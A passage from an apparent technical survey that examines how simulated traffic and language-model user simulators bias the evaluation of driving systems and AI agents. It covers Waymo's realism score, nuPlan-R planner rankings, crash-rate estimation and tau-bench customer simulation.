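Montali and colleagues treat 0.722 as the practical ceiling because a model would need a copy of the hidden answers to reach it. Road users that move at random score 0.155. Some measures separate good models from bad ones much better than others. On time to collision, even random movement scores 0.734, so nearly all scores fall between 0.73 and 0.88.

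The score rewards variety. In one comparison, a model that produced 32 different futures scored 11% higher than the same model repeating its single most likely future 32 times. An entry can also stray further from the recorded paths than another and still score higher. MVTE's road users were on average 3.9 m from their recorded positions, against 2.1 m for another entry, MTR+++, but MTR+++ scored lower, at 0.608.

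### One measure by hand

For the collision measure, suppose a simulated car hits something in 2 of its 32 rollouts and the recorded car hit nothing. Thirty rollouts agree with the recording, so the recorded outcome gets a probability of 30/32, or about 0.94. If the recorded car did hit something, only two rollouts agree, and the probability is 2/32, or about 0.06.

A probability of zero would make the logarithm infinite, so the challenge adds 0.1 to the count in each bin. With the two bins "collision" and "no collision", the exact figures become 30.1/32.2 = 0.935 and 2.1/32.2 = 0.065. A model that never collides gets 32.1/32.2 = 0.997 when the recording shows no collision, and 0.1/32.2 = 0.003 when it shows one.

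The score is calculated the same way whether or not the recorded collision really happened. Road users appear in the recordings as boxes, and the challenge counts any overlap between two boxes as a collision. If sensor noise makes one box slightly too long, the data may show a collision between two cars that stopped safely at a light. A model that stops them safely then gets 0.003, and one that crashes them in every rollout gets 0.997. Chang and colleagues show examples of this, along with a scene in which the recorded car touched the edge of the road. A simulated car that stayed on the road in that scene got almost no credit for it.

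In a scene with eight evaluated road users, two of whom overlap in the recording, the careful model's collision measure falls from 0.997 to about 0.75, which lowers the scene's total score by about 0.045. Li and colleagues found an overlap in 7.47% of 4,096 recorded scenes sampled from Waymo's dataset, and the share in nuPlan recordings was 13.62%. Most of these overlaps can't be real crashes, because a crash in 7.47% of eight-second scenes would mean one about every two minutes.

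But only 0.22% of the road users in the Waymo sample were involved. Even if every evaluated road user in the affected scenes overlapped with something, the collision measure would lower a careful model's overall total by only about 0.013 (0.0747 × 0.18), and the true loss is probably much smaller. The noise can therefore make the score for a single scene badly wrong while having little effect on the overall total. It could still matter at the top of a ranking, since the two best results of 2023 were only 0.009 apart.

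### Real collisions

Clean recordings would not fully solve the problem, because the collision measure doesn't give the best score to models with the right crash rate. In a situation where real drivers crash 5% of the time, a faithful model also crashes in 5% of rollouts. It scores 0.95 in the 95% of cases where the recording shows no crash and 0.05 in the rest, for an average of 0.905. A model that never crashes scores nearly 1 in the first group and nearly 0 in the second, for an average of about 0.95. The model that never crashes scores higher whenever the real crash risk is below one half.

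This happens because the challenge averages probabilities across road users and scenes. If it had averaged their logarithms, as the ideal formula does, the faithful model would have scored higher, because near-zero probabilities lower an average of logarithms much more. So this measure departs from the challenge's stated aim of matching the full distribution of human behaviour, and it does so for the events that matter most in a safety test.

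Entrants seem to have noticed that avoiding collisions raises their scores. Several of the 2023 entries included a component to reduce collisions, and one generated whole futures and discarded those that contained a crash. Montali and colleagues describe this as trimming the tail of the distribution, since distracted drivers exist and a poor driving system ought to collide with some of them. They add that discarding crashes can also remove those the automated car caused, which makes the car look safer than it is.

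This also limits how much a model can gain from noise. Overlaps involve few road users, so a model usually scores best by avoiding collisions. Reproducing an overlap raises the score only where the opening second reveals it, for instance because two boxes already overlap.

### Valid behaviour that the recording doesn't show

More broadly, Chang and colleagues object that the score favours reproducing the recording over other valid behaviour. In their main example, the recorded car turned into a parking lot, while their simulated car continued straight along the road without touching the curb. This was ordinary driving, but the simulated car got a low score on the map measures.

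The low score is clearly misleading about that one car, but it is less clear that the method is flawed. If some drivers at that spot turn into the parking lot, a realistic model should turn there in some of its 32 rollouts, and a model that never does so is missing a piece of human behaviour. Any score based on likelihood will sometimes rate a good model too low in a single scene, but much of this averages out over thousands of scenes. Chang and colleagues also have a stake in the matter, because they propose a model trained by self-play, which does less to make a model copy what people did. Still, they seem right that the score measures similarity to the recordings, which is not the same as safe driving.

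Their complaint about pedestrians is harder to answer, because the challenge scores pedestrians and cyclists with the same nine measures as cars, and none of these records whether a pedestrian uses the sidewalk or the crosswalk. Distance to the road edge captures a little of this, but it is the same for someone on a crosswalk and someone who crosses the same road ten metres further along, and a driving system may well treat those two people differently. When Chang and colleagues scored only pedestrians and cyclists, their model reached 0.729, compared with 0.648 for self-play without human data. That is a clear gain in how these road users move, but it doesn't show whether they cross in the right places.

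### A more realistic model that collides more

In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues published a comparison of the imitation model SMART with their own two self-play models, one with the human-data anchor and one without. The realism scores and the collision results favored different models.

| | SMART | Self-play with anchor | Self-play alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving used | 52 days | 30 minutes | none |
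| Realism score | 0.755 | 0.725 | 0.680 |
| Collisions when the model controls everyone | 6.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Collisions among replayed road users | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

Half an hour of human driving data closed more than half of the gap in realism between pure self-play and SMART. More human data did not raise the score further, which the researchers attribute to the quality of the anchor. Much of the anchor's correction was to speed. On average, the simulated cars were 13.3 m ahead of or behind their recorded positions without the anchor and 5.6 m with it, while their average sideways error fell from 2.4 m to 1.3 m.

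Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that resembling recorded drivers does not necessarily make a model safe or competent. Even if a simulated person only needs to be realistic, SMART's extra collisions are a flaw, because real people crash in far fewer than 6% of nine-second scenes. Yet these collisions barely lower its total score. Where the recording shows no collision, a model whose road users collide in 6.1% of rollouts scores about 0.94 on the collision measure, and one with a rate of 0.2% scores about 0.998. With the 2023 weights, this difference changes the total by only about 0.01, which a model can easily make up by matching recorded speeds a little better.

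Chang and colleagues report almost equal total scores for pure self-play (0.710) and SMART (0.720), in their version without extra closed-loop training. But in the rollout closest to the recording, out of 32, the average distance from the recorded path was 12.7 m for self-play and 1.8 m for SMART. Self-play did much worse on the movement measures (0.327 against 0.450) and slightly better on the interaction measures (0.751 against 0.725), and the weighted total mostly hid the difference. A developer who wants to test how a car merges in front of other drivers should therefore look at the separate measures first, since two models with the same total can fail in different ways.

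### Comparing scores across years

SMART's 0.755 is higher than the 0.722 that an exact copy of the recordings scored in 2023, but the two totals come from different versions of the scoring, so they don't show that SMART is more realistic than the recordings. The 0.722 already includes Waymo's December 2023 correction to the calculation of collisions and road departures, so the difference comes from later changes to the scoring.

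One of these changes is to the weights. Li and colleagues report nine component scores and a total of 0.723 for VBD, a diffusion-based traffic model. With the 2023 weights, the same nine scores would total about 0.64. At least one component must also work differently now, because VBD scores 0.563 on turning acceleration, while the exact copy scored only 0.489 in 2023. Changing the scoring rules can therefore move a total by about 0.08, nearly three times the gap between SMART and the anchored self-play model.

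Even scores from the same period may not be comparable across studies, and comparisons within one study are much more reliable. Chang and colleagues evaluated their main models on cars only, in 2% of the validation scenes, while pedestrians and cyclists moved as recorded. Their pure self-play model scored 0.710, and Cornelisse and colleagues' scored 0.680. The two studies also trained their models differently, so the gap is weak evidence of which model drives more like a person.

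### Beyond eight recorded seconds

A high score is good evidence that a model's road users resemble those in Waymo's recordings for eight seconds after a normal start. That is useful for testing everyday driving, but developers also want to know about rare crashes, and the score barely reflects differences in how often these occur. If one model's road users collide once in 1,000 rollouts and another's once in 100,000, the models' total scores differ by only about 0.0002 under the 2023 weights when the recordings show no collisions. Researchers have to check crash rates separately, using crash statistics rather than the recordings, which contain few examples of the worst driving.

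The task also leaves out some dangerous situations. To keep the 2023 challenge simple, Montali and colleagues assumed that nobody enters or leaves the scene during the eight seconds, and the scoring ignores recorded road users who appear later. The test therefore excludes cases such as a child running out from behind a parked van, although a driving system has to be ready for them.

The score also depends on which recordings the simulated driving is compared with. Li and colleagues took Nexus, a model trained on nuPlan, and scored it on Waymo's scenes without retraining. It reached 0.609, well below VBD's 0.723. The two models differ in design as well as training data, so the change of dataset may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model that scores well on Waymo's recordings may not do well in a city with different roads and habits. Cornelisse and colleagues also caution that half an hour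 of driving may have been enough in their own study partly because the driving in Waymo's dataset is so uniform.

For anyone testing a driving system, the biggest gap in the scoring is that a model can score lower when it updates often enough to react in time. The challenge requires ten updates per second. Wayformer, a motion-prediction model that Waymo's researchers ran as a baseline, scored 0.575 when it updated its plans twice per second and 0.338 when it updated them ten times per second. It had not been trained in a closed loop, so more frequent updates probably gave its errors more chances to build up. MTR+++ updated only every two seconds and still scored close to the winner. A simulated driver built that way could take up to two seconds to react when the car in front brakes.

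The recordings can't reveal this weakness, because the people in them were reacting to the automated car as it drove at the time. In the challenge, the entrant's own model moves the automated car, normally in much the same way as in the recording. Montali and colleagues suggest having Waymo supply a driving system that entrants don't control, which would at least expose models that fail to react. But it would not show whether the reactions were humanlike. If the new system stops at a green light for no reason, there is no recording of what the driver behind it would have done.

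## How simulated traffic changes a driving system's results

A planner can gain or lose many points on a benchmark when only the traffic around it changes. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the IDM cars in the nuPlan benchmark with cars that a diffusion model steers, and scored the same eight planners in both kinds of traffic. They also replayed the recorded human driver's path and scored it like a planner's. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines measures such as collisions, progress and comfort. These are the results on a set of difficult, unusual scenes:

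| Planner | Type | IDM traffic | Learned traffic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | replay | 68.80 | 85.85 | +17.05 |
| PlanTF | learned | 60.34 | 73.41 | +13.07 |
| Diffusion-Planner | learned | 68.83 | 75.70 | +6.87 |
| UrbanDriver | learned | 49.06 | 55.71 | +6.65 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 42.80 | 46.13 | +3.33 |
| RasterModel | learned | 52.44 | 51.12 | −1.32 |
| IDM | rules | 62.26 | 57.49 | −4.77 |
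| PDM-Closed | rules | 75.19 | 67.33 | −7.86 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules plus learning | 76.07 | 67.44 | −8.63 |

PDM-Closed leads Diffusion-Planner by 6.4 points among IDM cars but trails it by 8.4 points among cars controlled by learned models, so a developer's choice of planner would depend on the simulated traffic. On a second set of randomly chosen scenes, the order stays the same, but the 8.4-point gap shrinks to 2.2.

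On the hard set, the gaps between the planners under the two traffic models are 14.7 points apart, so at least one must differ from the true gap by 7.4 points or more. The scores alone don't show which one.

### When the planner and the traffic share a rule

Peng and colleagues attribute the result to the IDM traffic, and PDM-Closed's design makes this plausible. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that cannot change lanes and uses the IDM to generate 15 candidate paths with different target speeds. It assumes that everyone else will keep their current velocity for four seconds, scores the candidates and follows the best one.

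These limitations do little harm among IDM cars, which give way readily and never cut in or edge past. PDM-Closed has few ways to respond to the learned cars, which do both. In the learned traffic, it still avoided major failures in 80.9% of the hard scenes, compared with 84.2% for Diffusion-Planner. But it scored above half the maximum on every core measure in only 46.7% of scenes, compared with 64.7% for Diffusion-Planner. Much of its deficit therefore probably comes from faults milder than a crash.

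The recorded driver's rise from 68.80 to 85.85 is good evidence that the new traffic stays near the recording, but weak evidence that it responds to an unfamiliar planner as people would. A fair test should give a competent human a high score, but a replayed driver can't react. IDM cars soon leave their recorded positions, and the replayed driver then steers into gaps that have closed. In nuPlan-R, only the cars that interact most with the planner react, while the rest repeat their recorded movements, so the scene stays closer to the one the human drove through.

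Like log replay, traffic that stays near the recording may also favour planners that learned to imitate recorded drivers. And because a diffusion model controls the new traffic, it may move in ways that suit a diffusion planner. Neither effect seems to fully explain the results in the table. PlanTF is not a diffusion planner, yet it gained almost twice as much as Diffusion-Planner, and RasterModel, which also learned from data, did slightly worse.

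Peng and colleagues checked their traffic against recordings. They measured the difference between the simulated and recorded distributions of time to collision, and the learned traffic came much closer to the recordings (1.49, against 6.15 for the IDM). Diffusion-Planner drove the car under test throughout this check, so the result supports the traffic's realism around that planner. The traffic could be less realistic around PDM-Closed, which drives differently. The study also did not test either planner on real roads, so there are no road results to show which ranking of the planners is correct.

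Distelzweig and colleagues ran a broader test of four planners against eight kinds of traffic, including IDM cars, replayed cars, SMART and self-play networks with different driving styles. Sharing a rule with the traffic did not always help. In scenes with many interactions, the two rule-based planners both scored higher against five of the seven other kinds of traffic than they did among IDM cars. PDM scored 24.0 among IDM cars, 34.0 among aggressive cars and 16.5 among cautious ones, which tended to block its way. The simulator also removes cars that reach their destination, so fast traffic may have cleared the road sooner.

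The matching effect was much clearer for a planner trained by self-play. It caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself, but its collision rate among IDM cars was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve over 100 billion training steps. Tests of AI agents raise a similar concern when the same language model plays both the agent and the user.

Despite these effects, the four planners ranked in the same order against all eight kinds of traffic. The choice of scenes affected the ranking more, with the self-play planner first in the interactive scenes and PDM first in randomly chosen ones. In nuPlan-R, however, a change of traffic did reverse a ranking.

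### A pedestrian that makes the car look worse

Simple road-user models can bias a driving system's results in either direction. IDM traffic makes an aggressive driving system look better than it is, whereas CARLA's default pedestrian can make a driving system look more dangerous than it is.

In their zebra-crossing experiment, published in January 2026, Wang and colleagues tested two driving systems against both the default pedestrian and the human-like COMMOTIONS model. The driving systems were CARLA's simple built-in controller and Autoware, an open-source system with its own perception, planning and control. They ran each of the four pairings 20 times at each of four arrival times between 6 and 18 seconds, for 320 runs in total.

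Neither CARLA's controller nor Autoware hit a COMMOTIONS pedestrian. The default pedestrian had several collisions, most often when the car was 10 to 14 seconds away. At an arrival time of 6 seconds, CARLA's controller braked harder than 2.5 m/s² in more than 80% of runs with the default pedestrian. With COMMOTIONS pedestrians, the figure stayed below 20% at every arrival time, and Autoware hardly ever braked that hard.

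A developer who used only the default pedestrian might therefore spend weeks fixing collisions that depend on that pedestrian having no real model of deciding to cross. But the absence of collisions with COMMOTIONS pedestrians doesn't establish that Autoware is safe. Each system met these pedestrians 80 times, and zero collisions in 80 independent runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3.7%, which would be intolerable on a street. The COMMOTIONS model has some support because it matched the outcomes of interactions between people in a driving and walking simulator, but nobody has checked the collision results against Autoware's behaviour around real pedestrians.

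The choice of pedestrian can also change how a developer tunes the car. Wang and colleagues adjusted the distance at which CARLA's controller starts an emergency stop. For each of 100 simulated individuals, they first searched for the arrival time that produced the closest encounter with the car. In eight cases, the car and the pedestrian passed the same point less than 1.5 seconds apart. They tuned the braking distance separately on these eight cases, on eight random COMMOTIONS cases, and on eight encounters with a "jaywalker" model that can dash, freeze or retreat in the road. Then they tested each resulting distance on the closest encounters of all 100 individuals.

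| Tuned on | Smallest time gap | Runs with hard braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default setting) | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Closest COMMOTIONS cases | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random COMMOTIONS cases | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

The car tuned with the jaywalker was more cautious. It kept every gap above 1.5 seconds but braked hard more often and lost more time. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for tuning on human-like pedestrians. But the comparison favours that conclusion, because the test pedestrians all came from COMMOTIONS and the eight closest cases were part of the test. A fairer comparison would use a third pedestrian model or real people.

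### Estimating a crash rate

Benchmark points are hard to relate to safety, so some researchers estimate crashes per mile instead. They build a *naturalistic driving environment*, a traffic model in which ordinary behaviour and mistakes are meant to occur as often as they do on real roads. The crash rate is then an average over that traffic:

crash rate = E[P(crash | x)], with x drawn from P

Here x contains the starting positions and everything the surrounding vehicles do, and P gives the probability of each x in ordinary traffic. The obvious method, drawing many cases from P and counting the crashes, requires about 33 million simulated miles to observe 100 crashes at a rate of three per million miles.

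The remedy is to make dangerous cases more common and correct for this afterwards. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, look at each moment for the surrounding vehicle that poses the greatest danger. They measure danger by multiplying the natural probability of each action by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash. They make that vehicle's dangerous actions more likely and leave everyone else's behaviour alone. If q is the new distribution, the estimate from n runs is:

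crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × P(crash | xᵢ)

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a dangerous cut-in, and the car under test crashes in 20% of those encounters and in no others. Its true crash rate is one in 50,000 encounters. An ordinary simulation of 1,000 encounters would probably contain no cut-ins. If the simulator makes half of the encounters cut-ins, it produces about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is again one in 50,000.

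Researchers call such an estimate unbiased in the sense that the oversampling adds no bias. The weights still contain P, the modelled frequency. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate will be half the true rate, however many runs the developer adds.

When people make several kinds of mistakes, each kind adds to the crash rate its frequency times the chance that the system crashes when it occurs. An error in one frequency therefore affects some systems more than others. In this invented example, the model has the right total number of mistakes (16 per million miles) but the wrong mix.

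| Mistake by another driver | Real frequency | Modelled frequency | System A crashes | System B crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless lane change | 10 | 14 | 10% of the time | 25% of the time |
| Running a red light | 6 | 2 | 50% of the time | 10% of the time |

On real roads, system A would have 4.0 crashes per million miles and system B would have 3.1. In the simulation, A has 2.4 and B has 3.7, so A wrongly appears safer.

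### Small errors and rare mistakes

The frequencies can be wrong even when a model fits the recordings well. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes an automated car following a human driver. If the model slightly misrepresents how the driver's speed varies, the error in the gap between the cars builds up over the rollout. Very short gaps may then become too rare, which makes the estimated crash rate too low. Yan and colleagues built their traffic from about 8,200 hours of recorded highway driving, then adjusted the probabilities of individual actions so that the long-run traffic also matched the recordings.

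Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, focus on the rarest driving actions. Their neural network predicts the average and spread of a vehicle's next acceleration, and a random draw determines the deviation from that average. When the draws came from a Gaussian (a bell curve), simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, although the real rate of about 2 per million miles implies about 70. Using a distribution with more frequent extreme deviations produced 3.1 crashes per million miles.

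So of two models built on the same predictions, one can produce crashes and the other none. It is less certain that the new distribution is right. In the data, deviations beyond five predicted standard deviations were about 71,000 times as common as the Gaussian implied. If the comparison was with a standard Gaussian, they made up about 4% of all deviations, the mathematical maximum when the spread is correct. The network therefore probably underestimated the spread, and a wider Gaussian might also have produced crashes. The match with real crash rates is also imprecise, because the reported test statistic implies only about four simulated crashes, if Chen and colleagues calculated it as they did for the Gaussian.

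### Calibrating mistakes to crash statistics

Liu and colleagues adjust how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the simulated crashes resemble real ones. At each step, a driver has a small probability of making a mistake, which consists of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. This can cause a dangerous cut-in, a missed red light or a conflict in a roundabout. The categories of error come from a US survey of crash causes, which attributes 41% of crashes to failures of recognition, 33% to poor decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleep-related factors.

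The calibration has four steps:

1. Use studies of what causes crashes to set how much each type of error i contributes to each type of crash k. Call this contribution A(k, i).
2. Give each error a multiplier I(i) and predict the new frequency of each crash type as the sum of A(k, i) × I(i) over all errors.
3. Choose multipliers between 0.5 and 2 that bring the predictions as close as possible to the real crash statistics.
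4. Change the error probabilities accordingly, run the traffic again, and repeat.

The second step assumes that crash rate is proportional to error frequency, so doubling how often an error occurs doubles the crashes it causes. Liu and colleagues say that this holds only for small changes, so they limit each multiplier and repeat the process. The assumption would fail for crashes that happen only when two drivers are inattentive at once, because doubling inattention would roughly quadruple them. Repeating the process can correct for this because a new run and calibration follow each adjustment.

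*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports that human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles in a simulated version of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types also resembled Ann Arbor's.

This is a close match, but the procedure fits the simulated traffic to crash statistics, so the match mostly shows that the fitting worked. A stronger test would be to predict crashes in a city whose statistics weren't used for calibration. The researchers had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

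A model can also match the human crash rate while misrepresenting how often drivers make mistakes and how well others evade them. Suppose real drivers make 10 serious mistakes per million miles and 30% of them end in a crash, because the other driver usually brakes or swerves in time. If simulated drivers are worse at evading and crash after 50% of mistakes, calibrating the model to the human rate of 3 crashes per million miles will give 6 mistakes over that distance. But a driving system that crashes after 20% of other people's mistakes would have 2 crashes per million miles on the road and only 1.2 in the simulation. Ruling out this error requires evidence on near misses or evasive manoeuvres in addition to crash statistics.

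### What the crash rate says about Autoware

Liu and colleagues then ran Autoware in this traffic for about 3,500 laps and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier paper on the same simulator, reported 4.16 crashes per thousand miles and a human rate of 1.86 per million, which puts Autoware at about 2,000 times the human rate. This twofold difference between the estimates hardly matters for Autoware, because no plausible error in the simulated traffic would explain such a large gap from human drivers, but it could determine whether a system about as safe as a human driver passes.

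Some of the findings don't depend on the frequencies. When another car slightly encroached on its path in a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned and got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it, and they would have needed to fix it however often real drivers encroach. Autoware also failed to slow for aggressive drivers who entered roundabouts without giving way. That weakness is real too, but its effect on the crash rate depends on how many such drivers the model contains.

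The estimate also excludes perception errors, because the simulator gave Autoware the true positions of everything around it. Liu and colleagues later drove a real car with Autoware around the Mcity track and again saw several kinds of crashes. The surrounding cars were still virtual, so this tested the physical vehicle but not the simulated drivers. They also ran a Tesla with Full Self-Driving through ten encounters with a dummy car or a dummy child on moving platforms. The Tesla passed all ten, but ten encounters are far too few to estimate a crash rate.

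### Comparisons with real fleets

Most checks on these models compare simulated human drivers with real ones on crash rates, types of crashes and, in some recent work, the seconds before impact. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared generated crashes with reconstructed real ones and found that vehicles in two earlier generators accelerated into the conflict, whereas real drivers increasingly braked. Such checks make the simulated crashes more believable, but they don't show that a driving system's simulated crash rate predicts its rate on the road.

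Chen and colleagues come closest to a comparison with automated fleets. They fitted their model to recordings of Waymo's cars, and their simulation produced 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with published rates of 0.6 to 1.0 for automated vehicles. But the simulated cars were controlled by a statistical imitation of Waymo's driving, not by Waymo's software, so the comparison tests a model of automated cars rather than a method for testing a particular driving system.

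None of these studies compared a driving system's estimated crash rate among simulated road users with its known record on public roads. None includes a comparable fleet record for Autoware, the system they tested most thoroughly. A direct comparison would need the same software version, similar roads and the same definition of a crash. Until someone makes one, the size and direction of the simulator bias in these crash rates remain unknown.

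## How language-model user simulators are built

Developers usually build a user simulator by writing a paragraph of instructions for a language model to act out, whereas most road-user models start from recordings of traffic. Before language models, researchers often fit simulated users to recorded dialogues, so in this respect the newer simulators depend less on data about people.

### From agendas to language models

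Researchers first built user simulators to train dialogue systems, such as a telephone service that books restaurant tables. These systems learned by trial and error, which takes too many conversations to be practical with real users, according to *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2017). In 2006, Jost Schatzmann and colleagues published a survey of statistical methods for simulating users.

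The best-known rule-based design, which Schatzmann also helped develop, gives the simulated user an agenda. As *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes it, the simulator draws a random goal, hides it from the dialogue system and keeps a stack of things the user still has to do. If the goal is to find an Italian restaurant for Friday and get its phone number, the stack might hold "state the cuisine", "state the day", "ask for the phone number" and "say goodbye". The simulator works down from the top. If the system offers Thursday, the simulator puts a correction on top of the stack. The simulated user never forgets or changes its goal unless someone writes a rule for that.

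Statistical simulators instead estimate a probability from recorded dialogues:

P(next user act | everything the user and the system have said so far)

An act is the function of a message, such as asking for a price, rather than its wording. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) points out that somebody has to label every act in the recordings, and that the resulting model only works with systems that use the same set of acts. Some of these models were very small, such as the one in *Natural Language Generation as Planning under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Its simulated user could accept what the system proposed, do something else or quit, with probabilities that depended only on how many attributes the system had just presented. The researchers had not yet estimated those probabilities from real people.

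Language models made the labels unnecessary because they can write the user's words from a plain description of who he is and what he wants. They also made the recordings optional.

### One τ-bench task from start to finish

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, print a complete retail run in which GPT-4o is the agent and GPT-4 plays the customer.

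The hidden instruction gives the customer a name, Yusuf Rossi, a ZIP code and an order number. He wants to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB (multicoloured) lighting is available, he will take one with no backlight. He is detail-oriented and wants to settle everything in one go.

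The agent doesn't receive this instruction. It has a written policy and 15 tools for tasks such as looking up orders and exchanging items. Under the policy, it must identify the customer, list the details of any change and get an explicit yes. It can make only one exchange per order, so it must first find out all the items the customer wants to exchange. The customer can't see the policy or the tool calls.

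The simulated customer opened with the order number and asked about "a couple of exchanges" without naming the items. Many real customers would have named them straight away. When the agent asked for his email address, he said he was not comfortable sharing it in chat and offered his name and ZIP code. The instruction contained no email address, so the language model made up an excuse. A real customer would probably just type the address, which the shop already has on file. In another printed run, the simulator filled the same gap by inventing an address that matched no account.

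The agent then asked for the details of the items. The simulator described only the keyboard, although its instruction was to settle everything at once. A real customer who wanted that would probably have mentioned the thermostat too.

Yao and colleagues fix the simulated user's preferences in advance so that only one final state of the database is correct. In one conversation, the RGB keyboard was out of stock, so the agent offered one with no backlight for $269.16 and one with a white backlight for $244.91. The simulator chose the one with no backlight, as instructed, and quoted its ten-digit item number. A real person who had wanted coloured lights might well have preferred white ones to none, especially for $24 less, or asked when the RGB model would be back.

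When the agent asked for confirmation, the simulator agreed, again without mentioning the thermostat. The agent exchanged the keyboard, which changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The simulator brought up the thermostat only after that. The agent found the right model and tried a second exchange, but the tool rejected it because the order no longer counted as delivered. The agent then transferred the case to a human, and the printed run ends there.

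Normally, the simulator ends the conversation by sending a fixed stop message. The benchmark then computes the score:

score = (database is correct) × (agent gave all required information)

Each factor is 1 or 0. This run fails because the correct database contains one exchange with both items. The task didn't require the agent to give the customer any particular information. In another task, the agent has to tell the customer two amounts of money, and the program searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The check is fast and needs no human judge, but it misses some faults. For example, an agent that makes the right exchange without getting the customer's confirmation still passes.

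Yao and colleagues count the Rossi run as the agent's failure. That is reasonable, because the policy required the agent to collect all the items, the customer had mentioned a couple of exchanges, and real customers don't know the shop's rules either. But the agent would probably have passed if the simulator had named both items when asked. Its true success rate therefore depends on how often real customers name everything at once, which τ-bench does not estimate.

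### Repeated runs and simulator errors

A language model samples its words, so the same task produces a different conversation each time. At about $0.23 per retail conversation for the simulated customer, repeating a task is affordable. Yao and colleagues report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs. If it succeeded in c of n runs of a task, the estimate is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

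Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. With 6 successes in 8 runs, pass^1 is 0.75 and pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54. GPT-4o's retail score fell from about 61% on pass^1 to below 25% on pass^8. Pass^k measures how consistent the agent is across one language model's variations on a fixed instruction. Real customers with the same problem probably vary more.

Simulator errors cause some failures, and estimates of how many differ widely. For the conference version, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of running the simulated airline customer: replying directly, reasoning before replying, having a language model check each reply, and revising replies that failed the check. They read 50 failed runs for each method and attributed only 2% to 4% to the simulator. The same agent's success rate ranged from 30.0% to 40.6% across the four methods, but each had about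 150 runs, so some of that spread may be chance.

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, had two people review every message from the simulated customer. The reviewers found a simulator error rate of 47% in airline conversations and 40% in retail ones. The rate of critical errors, which made the task impossible to complete, was 13% in airline and 12% in retail. GPT-4.1, the agent in these conversations, failed 44% of airline tasks and 26% of retail tasks in the main experiments. If the reviewed conversations failed at similar rates, critical simulator errors would account for about three in ten airline failures and almost half of retail failures.

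The two studies used different models and somewhat different tasks, and only 50 of the reviewed conversations were retail. Even so, it would be unwise to assume the simulator causes only 2% to 4% of failures.

### Personas and profiles

A plain role prompt leaves the language model to fill in whatever the instruction omits. A persona, which is a short description of the customer, can supply some of the missing detail. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues randomly assigned each task an easy persona, a hard one or none. The easy customer is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient and confirms each step. The hard one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, shares information only when asked and worries that restarting her phone will delete her photos.

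Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. When the simulated customer had no persona, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. Leaving out the persona therefore doesn't produce an average customer, or even an easy one. Barres and colleagues wrote both personas, so the gap between them shows that agents are sensitive to the customer's manner, but not how much worse they would do with real retired librarians.

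Developers can also base a profile on a real person. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise up to 20 of each person's earliest responses into a profile of interests, possible demographics and communication style. Developers can do the same with a single recorded session, using a language model to extract the user's goal, constraints and style. The simulator then plays that user with a new agent.

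In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulators with user profiles matched human ratings of assistants more closely than simulators without profiles. But as the profiles became more detailed, the simulators followed the described interaction style less well.

### Rules about what to reveal

Developers can also write rules about when the simulator may reveal information. In τ²-bench, the simulator must wait for the agent to ask for specific information, and it must treat anything missing from its scenario as unknown. If the agent requests several actions at once, the simulator must ask for one at a time. Each scenario can list what the customer knows and doesn't know. One retail scenario lists the customer's email address as something he doesn't remember, so the language model doesn't have to invent an address or an excuse.

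These rules make conversations more predictable, but they are assumptions about people, like the desired time headway in the IDM. Some customers tell the whole story in their first message, and many would restart the phone and check the settings without asking for separate instructions. A simulated user that waits for questions makes the test harder for an agent that forgets to ask. Barres and colleagues report no measurements of real customers to support the rules.

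### A customer with a phone

The simulated customers in τ-bench can only talk. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, simulated customers also have a simulated phone, with 15 functions for reading its state and 15 for changing it. This ties the customer's reports to the phone's state, which the benchmark can check.

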